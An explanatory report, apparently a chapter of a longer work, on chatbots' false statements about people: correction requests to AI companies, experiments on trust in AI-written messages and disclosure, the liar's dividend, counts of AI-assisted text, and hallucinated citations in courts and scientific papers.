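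A company can deal with a reported error even if it cannot prevent every error. When Marrowby sends in the *Courier*'s item, the company only has to stop its products from connecting one named woman with one prison sentence. A narrow filter could do most of that without solving hallucination. James Keene's allegation that Google repeated a false claim more than a year after he first complained is therefore serious.

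Critics say that companies fix the errors that become expensive. The timing in Starbuck's case fits that view. He complained for almost nine months without getting a lasting correction, but Meta AI's answers were accurate three days after he sued. Google acted on Gemma within hours of a senator's letter. However, publicity also gives a chatbot with web access new pages to read. Meta AI's improved answer mentioned the lawsuit, so the improvement may have owed as much to news coverage as to Meta's engineers. The names in ChatGPT's filter don't fully fit the critics' view either, since OpenAI blocked Zittrain's name without a request from him and left out Walters, who was suing.

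The critics are probably right that cost decides which complaints get a careful response, because checking evidence takes staff time and a bookkeeper who lost one client poses little threat to Google. But the public cases aren't enough to be sure, because they leave out both the private people whose complaints companies ignored and those who got a quick correction and never mentioned it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the correction channels, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit 200 people, each the subject of a false statement that a chatbot repeats. Half would complain through the company's form, and the other half would wait. After a month, the researchers would ask the chatbot about each person in several ways, sometimes without using the name, and check whether it still answered questions about others with the same name. They could repeat the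 questions when the company released its next model. To test the critics' claim, they could have a lawyer send half of the complaints and see whether those people got better corrections.

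## Experiments on trust between people when a machine may have written the message

A chatbot can affect how far people trust Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, without making any claim about her. If she has a chatbot write an email to a client, and he suspects that she did, he may wonder whether she meant what the email said. Researchers have studied this kind of doubt since before ChatGPT existed, mostly with online profiles, emails and social media posts.

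Researchers call this subject AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy define in *AI-Mediated Communication* as messages between people that an AI system has written, changed or suggested on a person's behalf. The definition covers everything from autocorrect to a complete email. It includes a chatbot that writes Marrowby's emails but not one that answers a stranger's question about her.

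AI can affect how much a recipient trusts the sender of a message in three ways. AI wording may change what the recipient thinks of the sender, even if the recipient never wonders who wrote the message. The sender may say that they used AI, and the recipient may think less of them for it. Or the recipient may suspect that the sender used AI, perhaps wrongly. Experiments have found that AI wording often raises trust, while disclosure and suspicion usually lower it.

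### What AI wording does when nobody mentions AI

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of the wording itself, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the person's own paragraph, a few bullet points or a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

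Another 10,017 people, who were told nothing about AI, rated the paragraphs and their writers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative, and the writers of those paragraphs 8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers about this tendency did not lead them to edit more.

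Röttger and colleagues then measured trust with money. Each of 802 new readers received 20p and decided how much of it to send to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so sending money made sense only if the reader trusted the writer. On average, readers sent 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 2.49p when AI had distorted the impression of the writer a lot and 0.58p when it had distorted it little.

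In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text message. The researchers randomly chose who could use Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that can be sent with one tap. Participants could not see whether their partner had the feature. By comparing people whose partner had it with people whose partner did not, the researchers estimated that using smart replies made the partner seem more cooperative and likeable. The replies tend to be cheerful, which probably explains part of the effect. In a second experiment, gloomy suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did.

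By contrast, the more people believed their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they found the partner, whether or not the partner had actually used them. This part of the study shows only a correlation. Curt, generic answers might have made a partner seem both unfriendly and machine-like, in which case the unfriendliness caused the suspicion rather than the reverse.

AI wording does not always help. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models alter each one using four prompts. On average, 214 LinkedIn users found the altered posts about as trustworthy as the originals. The quality of the original writing may explain why this result differs from the British study, in which Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed the impression most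 for weak writers. People who post on LinkedIn under their own names may already write with some care.

### Whether readers can tell

People who cannot recognise machine-written text may suspect the wrong messages. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested this ability in six experiments with 4,600 people, using self-descriptions like those on job, dating and accommodation sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Paying them for right answers did not improve their accuracy, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right.

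Participants tended to agree with one another, so they were not guessing at random. They took grammatical errors as a sign of a machine, although descriptions with errors were more likely to come from a human. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human, although these were equally common in human and machine descriptions. The researchers then used a program to pick machine-written descriptions with the features that people associate with humans. Participants judged 66% of these to be human, compared with 52% of the descriptions that humans had written.

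Those models are now very old, but Joos and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, when participants were right 49% of the time about whether AI had altered a post. In *A moral Turing test*, however, people recognised machine-written moral judgments more often than chance would predict, even after the researchers had tried to make the judgments sound human.

Readers are poor at detecting AI writing, so they often suspect people who wrote every word themselves. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), readers often treat wordiness and grammatical mistakes as signs of AI. Someone who writes stiffly, or in a second language, could therefore lose readers' trust without having used AI.

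### What suspicion costs

The classic experiments on suspicion used only text written by people. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed participants real profiles of Airbnb hosts and varied only who participants believed had written them. In the first experiment, half of the 389 participants thought the hosts had written all the profiles, and the other half thought an AI system had. Both groups gave the hosts an average trustworthiness rating of 66.64 out of 100.

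The result changed when participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. For the third experiment, the researchers picked 15 profiles that people tended to think were written by AI and 15 that people tended to think were written by humans. They showed ten of these to each of 208 new participants. The averages below come from the paper's statistical model.

| What participants believed or did | Human-seeming profiles | AI-seeming profiles |
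|---|---|---|
| Believed the hosts wrote all of them | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Believed AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed AI wrote some, and rated how likely that was for each profile | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Readers trusted the AI-seeming profiles slightly more than the others at first, but less than the others once they thought a machine had written some of the set. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

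The effect is real but fairly small, with AI-seeming profiles scoring 3 to 5 points out of 100 lower than human-seeming ones. In the last group, hosts whose profiles readers considered "definitely" AI scored 16.6 points below those considered "definitely" human. But readers chose those ratings themselves, and some probably decided that a profile was AI because they already disliked it. A clear label, which left readers no such choice, lowered scores by about 4 points.

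### What disclosure costs

Marrowby could avoid the guessing by telling clients that she uses AI. But Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that others trust people less when they disclose using AI. They ran 13 experiments, with over 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks included communication, data analysis and art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

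Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning that people saw using AI as a less proper way to do the job. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss. Neither did making it compulsory, though a compulsory disclosure might have been expected to seem less like a confession.

Keeping quiet is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. If Marrowby would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure (an invented ratio), she would do better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%. Readers can hardly ever identify AI text with confidence, so for most emails the chance of exposure is probably far lower. The penalty therefore falls mainly on honest people, and a voluntary disclosure policy gives everyone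 else a reason to ignore it.

How much people disclose about their use of AI may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line note or a detailed account of how AI had helped. Only the detailed account lowered their trust. Both kinds of disclosure made readers more likely to check the sources, which is useful if the article might contain errors. The study is small, and readers may expect different things from a newspaper than from a colleague.

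### Apologies, condolences and other personal messages

An apology or a letter of condolence is partly a display of effort, because the recipient takes the time spent writing it by hand as a sign that the writer cares. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that recipients object less to AI itself than to senders delegating work they should have done personally. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools considered them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones.

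*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that Liu and colleagues had participants read emails described as written without AI, with some AI help or by AI alone. Participants trusted an email less the more AI involvement its description mentioned. The 2024 paper's own experiment found no such effect for text messages. This may be because people expect less effort in a text than in an email, but other differences between the two experiments could also explain the results.

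*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people consider a message with an AI label weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Senders should therefore get less credit for kind messages and perhaps less blame for cruel ones. The *Human 2.0?* review describes some evidence for less blame, an experiment in which people whose conversations went badly partly blamed the AI that had suggested replies.

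### The liar's dividend

AI can also help people escape blame for things they really said or did. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets by calling true evidence fake. They were thinking mainly of deepfakes, which are realistic machine-made videos or recordings, but chatbots' false statements offer a similar excuse. If Matilda Marrowby, our imaginary solicitor, had gone to prison for fraud, she could tell a new client that the story came from a chatbot that had mixed her up with someone else.

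A denial of this kind is more credible when people think that fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability, namely the chance that a recording is fake even though it has passed whatever test people use to detect fakes:

chance of a fake = fakes that pass ÷ (fakes that pass + genuine recordings that pass)

Suppose the test catches 80% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine recordings. If one recording in ten is fake, then out of 1,000 recordings, 20 fakes and 855 genuine ones will pass, so a recording that passes has about a 2% chance of being fake. If half of all recordings are fake, that chance rises to 17%. A listener who wrongly believes that half are fake will also put the chance at 17%, so alarming news about fakes can help liars dismiss genuine recordings even when fakes are rare.

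Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, 15,287 American adults learned of real embarrassing remarks by four politicians, none of them still in office. Some read a report of the remarks and others saw a video. The researchers then attributed an invented response to the politician. In one version, the politician said it is hard to know what to believe when there is so much false information. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading a fake story.

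| Claim of misinformation compared with | Change in support for the politician (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Silence, written report, stressing uncertainty | +0.17 |
| Silence, written report, blaming opponents | +0.21 |
| Silence, video (four tests) | One gain of 0.14; three with no significant effect |
| An apology, written report, stressing uncertainty | +0.10 |
| A plain denial, written report, stressing uncertainty | +0.06, not significant |

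The gains in support after written reports are moderate by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, false claims that a report was misinformation reduced the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party viewed the politician a little more favourably.

The last row fits the theory least well. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone had heard of deepfakes, and the experiment did not show that blaming misinformation works better than saying "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may have become more believable, but their data cannot show whether this happened. The experiments also ended in November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The written versions tested claims of fake news in general, not claims that an AI had made something up.

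The failures with video may also be out of date, since fake videos have improved. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, allegedly while drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

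This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a politician who apologises has admitted the offence. Part of the gap may come from the harm the apology did, but how much is unknown because there was no group in which the politician stayed silent. The participants were also mostly students in their twenties who did not know the politicians.

People who know the speaker can be much harder to fool. In 2023 a Sudanese politician dismissed a leaked recording as AI-made, although investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to the politician's post and found that 91% expressed distrust of the denial and only 2% believed it. Many of the people replying pointed to inside jokes and overlapping voices that they thought no AI could imitate. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, and people who reply to a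 politician's posts are not a representative sample of the public.

Falsely claiming that evidence is fake can also help the person who does it, even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, notes that such a claim may delay a trial or force the other side to pay for experts. If Matilda told a client that a chatbot had invented her conviction, the client might not believe her but still have to find the court record.

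### Does false chatbot output make people trust each other less?

People who know that chatbots invent things, but cannot tell which messages come from a chatbot, may become warier of every message. A machine's error can also damage trust in a person, as when the fabricated quotations in Ars Technica gave readers a reason to doubt its journalists.

None of these experiments showed people false statements by a chatbot and then measured how much they trusted another person. The Airbnb and disclosure experiments varied what people believed about who or what had written something, and humans wrote all the Airbnb profiles. These experiments show that some people dislike AI authorship, but people might dislike it even if chatbots never made mistakes. The smart-reply study varied the wording, and its finding about suspicion is only a correlation.

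The LinkedIn experiment comes closest to testing made-up content. One of its four prompts asked the model to add an idea that was not in the original post, and the author never checked the addition. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy, but the same prompt also asked for a more engaging post, which may explain the higher ratings. Readers had no way of knowing that the idea was invented, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted if they had found out. It does suggest that unsupported additions may not reduce trust as long as nobody notices them.

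Experiments on the liar's dividend offer a little evidence on trust in general. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to lower people's trust in the media, but found no significant drop compared with silence. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. Participants in both studies saw only one or two such claims, so the results do not rule out a slow decline over years. Both studies also measured trust in the media, which is different from trust in a person such as a bookkeeper.

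A direct test would give participants a chatbot to use for a few weeks and let half of them discover that it had invented accusations against people. Everyone would then play the trust game from the British study with a stranger who had sent them a message. If the discovery made people send less money only when AI might have written the message, it would have made them warier of machines. It would have lowered their trust in people too if they also sent less when they knew a person had written the message.

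### Whether the penalty will fade

People may come to mind AI-written messages less as more people use AI, just as hardly anyone now minds a typed personal letter, which was once considered rude. University of Arizona researchers Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether disclosing AI use will continue to reduce trust.

Several results suggest that the trust penalty for using AI could fade. In the 2019 study, hosts were trusted no less when readers thought that AI had written every profile. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty, though still a penalty, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when a label disclosed the use of AI. Many of these experts favoured disclosure on principle. When they did not know who had written a summary, they tended to look for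 robotic phrases instead of judging the content, and a label made that search unnecessary. Most people are not machine-learning experts, but the result shows that the penalty is not a fixed part of human psychology.

The 2019 result offers limited reassurance because its readers imagined a website that wrote every host's profile, so no host had chosen to take a shortcut. Ordinary email is more like the mixed sets, in which readers trusted profiles less if they seemed AI-written. If the finding carries over to email, this loss of trust would be largest while some people use AI and others don't. It could therefore grow at first, and would shrink only when nearly everyone used AI.

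Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which AI labels had no significant effect on credibility, but the disclosure experiments published a year later found a consistent penalty. These studies can't show a trend over time because they used different tasks and different kinds of label. To look for a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment every few years. The Airbnb study would be a good candidate because its data and materials are public.

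The penalty may also fade for some messages and not for others. An invoice reminder only has to be clear and correct, so clients have little reason to care who wrote it. An apology has to show that the sender took some trouble, so it will mean less if everyone knows a machine can produce one in seconds. Readers might stop resenting AI and still learn less from what people write. Röttger and colleagues suggest that some employers may already be relying less on written applications and more on other evidence. For Marrowby, that could mean that potential clients ask for a telephone call or a reference because a well-written email no longer persuades them to hire her.

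## Counts and surveys of how ordinary machine-written text has become

People may stop minding AI-written messages once such messages are ordinary, so it matters how ordinary they already are. Normalisation is the process by which people come to use, pass on and cite machine-written text routinely. Suppose a client asks a chatbot about Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, and believes the answer without checking it. He pastes it into an email to his business partner as if he had written it himself. When the partner doubts it, the client replies that ChatGPT says so. Researchers can look for signs that people use machine-written text unchecked, pass it on as their own, and cite chatbots as evidence in disputes.

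The most plentiful evidence is about text that people pass on as their own, because they publish so much of it.

### Estimating the AI share from one word

Readers can hardly ever tell whether a machine wrote a particular paragraph, but researchers can estimate how many texts in a large collection had help from a language model. Models use some words more often than people do, and researchers base the estimate on how much more common those words suddenly become.

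The method treats the collection as a mixture of human and AI-assisted documents. For any one word:

share of all documents with the word = (1 − *β*) × *h* + *β* × *m*

Here *β* is the share of documents that had AI help, *h* is how often human documents contain the word, and *m* is how often AI-assisted ones do. If *q* stands for the left-hand side, then:

*β* = (*q* − *h*) ÷ (*m* − *h*)

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of the word "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, would have led to only 33%. If 75% of AI-assisted abstracts contained the word (an invented figure), then *β*, the share of abstracts that are AI-assisted, would be (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (0.75 − 0.33), or about 40%. In 100 abstracts, about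 20 of the 60 human-written ones and 30 of the 40 AI-assisted ones would then contain "these", which matches the observed 50%.

The estimate depends heavily on *m*, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain "these", which nobody can observe directly. If *m* were 60%, *β*, the share of abstracts that had AI help, would be 63%. If *m* were 100%, *β* would be 25%, so the frequency of this word alone implies that at least a quarter of the abstracts had AI help.

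Some researchers estimate *m* by having a model write or rewrite sample texts, but the result depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts, which estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%. They instead count papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain one of these words, so *m* is close to 100% and the minimum is close to the true share.

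### Complaints, press releases and web pages

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a mixture method to consumer complaints, press releases and job adverts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors, which judge one text at a time, on 5.1 million web pages. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. They also cite a count of AI use in American newspapers. The table lists these results alongside the one for biomedical papers.

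| Type of text | Date | Estimated AI share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | August 2024 | 18% | The text |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% | The text |
| Job adverts by small firms | October 2023 | Just under 10% | The text |
| United Nations press releases | Mid-2024 | 14% | The text |
| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% | Articles with any AI use |
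| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any AI use |
| Web pages | August 2026 | 24% | Pages with any AI use |

The last column explains much of the spread. A biomedical paper counts as having AI help if a chatbot edited a single paragraph, so people could have written most of the sentences even if 89% of papers had AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 68% for abstracts alone.

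Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures whose AI share they knew, and its estimates were usually one to three percentage points too high. Errors have been much larger on other collections of text. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, used a similar method and classified 13.7% of the abstracts from fiscal 2022 as AI-generated, although hardly anyone was using AI for them yet. Because of this error, the rise to 37.3% by 2026 is more informative than either figure alone.

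Liang and colleagues found that growth in AI use had levelled off by 2024. They thought that everyone inclined to use AI might already be doing so, or that newer models might be harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth on the web has since sped up, with the AI share rising by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is most common on the websites with the fewest links from other sites, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones. The least-linked sites include those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. In the newspaper count, AI use was also concentrated in small local papers. These sites and papers are the most likely to mention someone like Marrowby, so a chatbot that searches for her may well find a page that another chatbot helped to write.

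None of these counts measures accuracy, however. The totals include both a florist's opening-hours page tidied up with ChatGPT and a website that publishes invented accusations.

### Have people just changed their style?

Estimating AI use from word counts requires assuming that, without AI, people would have gone on writing much as before. But someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose may pick up its vocabulary and use it when writing without AI. If imitation had raised the human rate for "these" from 33% to 40%, the minimum AI share would fall from 25% to 17%.

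There is good evidence that people imitate chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, using a program to screen out scripted episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release.

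In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the level it was compared with between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already noticed such words in conference talks, but speakers often write those in advance.

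Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

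This makes the objection reasonable, but imitation probably explains only a small part of the rise of AI-associated words in written text. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that habits change more slowly than a chatbot can edit a paper, and that some writers now avoid those words. The decline of "delve" supports the second point. Its use in science podcasts later fell to 15% below the comparison, after the word had become notorious and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a publisher's mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of researchers said they used language models to help them write.

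The podcast study covers only English, and podcast hosts are not a typical sample of speakers. In any case, a person who has merely learned to say "meticulous" has not passed on a chatbot's claims about third parties.

### Invented citations in court

Invented citations are evidence that people did not check what a chatbot gave them, because anyone who looked for the source would have found that it did not exist. Word counts cannot show this. The citations are also false attributions that people pass on, as when a chatbot credits a judge with a ruling or a scholar with a paper and a lawyer or researcher signs the result.

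Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated content in legal filings. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, with a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

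The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better models, and says he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But in December 2025 the database held only 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Some of the other 232 will date from the last weeks of that year, and the rest are probably older decisions that he added later. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, though only a lot of late additions would remove the decline altogether.

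Most of the recent English cases involve people without lawyers, but professionals make the same mistake. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an extract in guestposter's blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another made-up case and then did so "at the end of the very next sentence".

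### Invented citations in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that papers in four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large catalogues of academic work. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or gaps in the catalogues, so the researchers counted only the failures above that earlier rate.

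Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes another audit, which found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The audit counted 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone for one biomedical collection. The audit's count is probably lower because, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it verified only references with an identification number, which many invented ones presumably lack. Its figures are therefore more useful for tracking the trend than for estimating the total.

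Zhao and colleagues found these errors mostly scattered in small numbers across many papers that otherwise cited real work, rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. Knowing how language models behave does not prevent such errors. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025.

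Many of the supposed authors are invented too. The real scholars named tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in similar genuine references. An extra citation does a prominent scholar little harm, and may even help, but it can also attach their name to a finding they never made or would dispute.

Review before publication catches few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from their first online versions to journals and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. Once published in a journal, such a reference has the authority of a human author and an editor. Other researchers may copy it, and it may enter the training data of later models.

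A study of service workers, cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), found that people don't check AI output mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. Checking also uses up the time that the tool saved. But errors can seriously harm the person who signs the work. The reporter responsible for the invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh lost their job.

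### Asking Grok to settle an argument

On X, users can tag Grok under someone else's post and ask whether it is true. Grok replies publicly, so everyone following the argument can read its answer. If a neighbour posts that Marrowby is a convicted fraudster, and Grok confuses her with Matilda and agrees, the accusation appears to be independently confirmed.

*Asking Grok* (2026) found that people use Grok mostly to request information or verify claims. Of the 69,157 posts it examined under which someone had made such a request, only 4.9% had received a Community Note, a correction or piece of context that volunteers on X write for misleading posts. Grok therefore often gives a verdict on posts that have no Community Note.

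*Fact-check?* (2026) notes that users' questions to Grok almost always consist of a bare "is this true?", so Grok has to work out which claim the user means. The paper sorts the disputes by subject, and one category is whether someone really said the words in a quotation. Grok can do harm there by confirming an invented quotation, which attributes to someone words they never said, or by rejecting a genuine one, which helps the speaker to deny it.

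Grok has also misidentified people. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, it told users that a man called Edward Crabtree had disarmed one of the attackers. The man who did so was Ahmed al Ahmed, a local shopkeeper. The false name seems to have come from a fake news site and had spread through posts on X before Grok repeated it. Unlike a human witness, who has seen something of the event, Grok may be relying on the same rumour that users are arguing about.

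Tagging Grok shows that users think a chatbot's answer will influence other readers, but it does not prove that they believe Grok themselves. Some may ask because they expect an answer that embarrasses their opponent, and would ignore any other answer.

### What people say in surveys

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 49% of respondents used chatbots and 40% thought AI would harm society.

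Chatbots are a less common source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets according to the University of Oxford, found that the share who used chatbots for news each week had risen from 7% to 10% in a year. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trusted the news, and that 6% trusted the answers in the UK. Among active users, 44% trusted them, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

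The wording of such questions affects the answers. The institute has long measured trust in news by asking whether people agree with the statement "I think you can trust most news most of the time". Someone who fully trusts the one newspaper they read may still disagree, because the statement is about most news.

Reports seem to conflict on how many people check the sources chatbots cite. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through, while The Decoder reports that 4% click regularly. Both could be right if the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed and about 10% of them use chatbots for news, since 42% of 10% is about 4%. The 42% is also self-reported, and in Pew's browsing study users hardly ever opened a source cited in an AI Overview.

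In a Pew survey from June 2025, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. This doesn't quite amount to support for labels, which can also make people trust honest users less. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a six-country survey, found that people were more comfortable with AI in the background, for tasks such as editing and translation. They expected news made largely by AI to be cheaper and faster but less trustworthy.

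### Why none of this shows what changed trust

Trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. It fell in 29 of the 48 markets in the same year that chatbot use grew, but chatbots may not be the cause. Nine in ten people do not use a chatbot for news in a given week, and they have other reasons for distrust. In 26 countries, large majorities told the institute that media owners and politicians had too much influence over the news, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. People could also be turning to chatbots because they have stopped trusting newspapers.

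Errors are also hard to measure with surveys, because people cannot report a false answer that they never recognised as false, and those who have heard of hallucinations may only have read about them in the news. Counts of AI text are even less useful for measuring trust, because they contain no information about readers.

Google introduced AI Overviews in different countries at different times, which allows a better test. Researchers could check whether trust changed soon after the summaries arrived in each country, compared with countries that did not yet have them. This would measure the effect of all the summaries, including the correct ones. To isolate the effect of errors, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly about how much they trust others, and record who had discovered a false answer between surveys.
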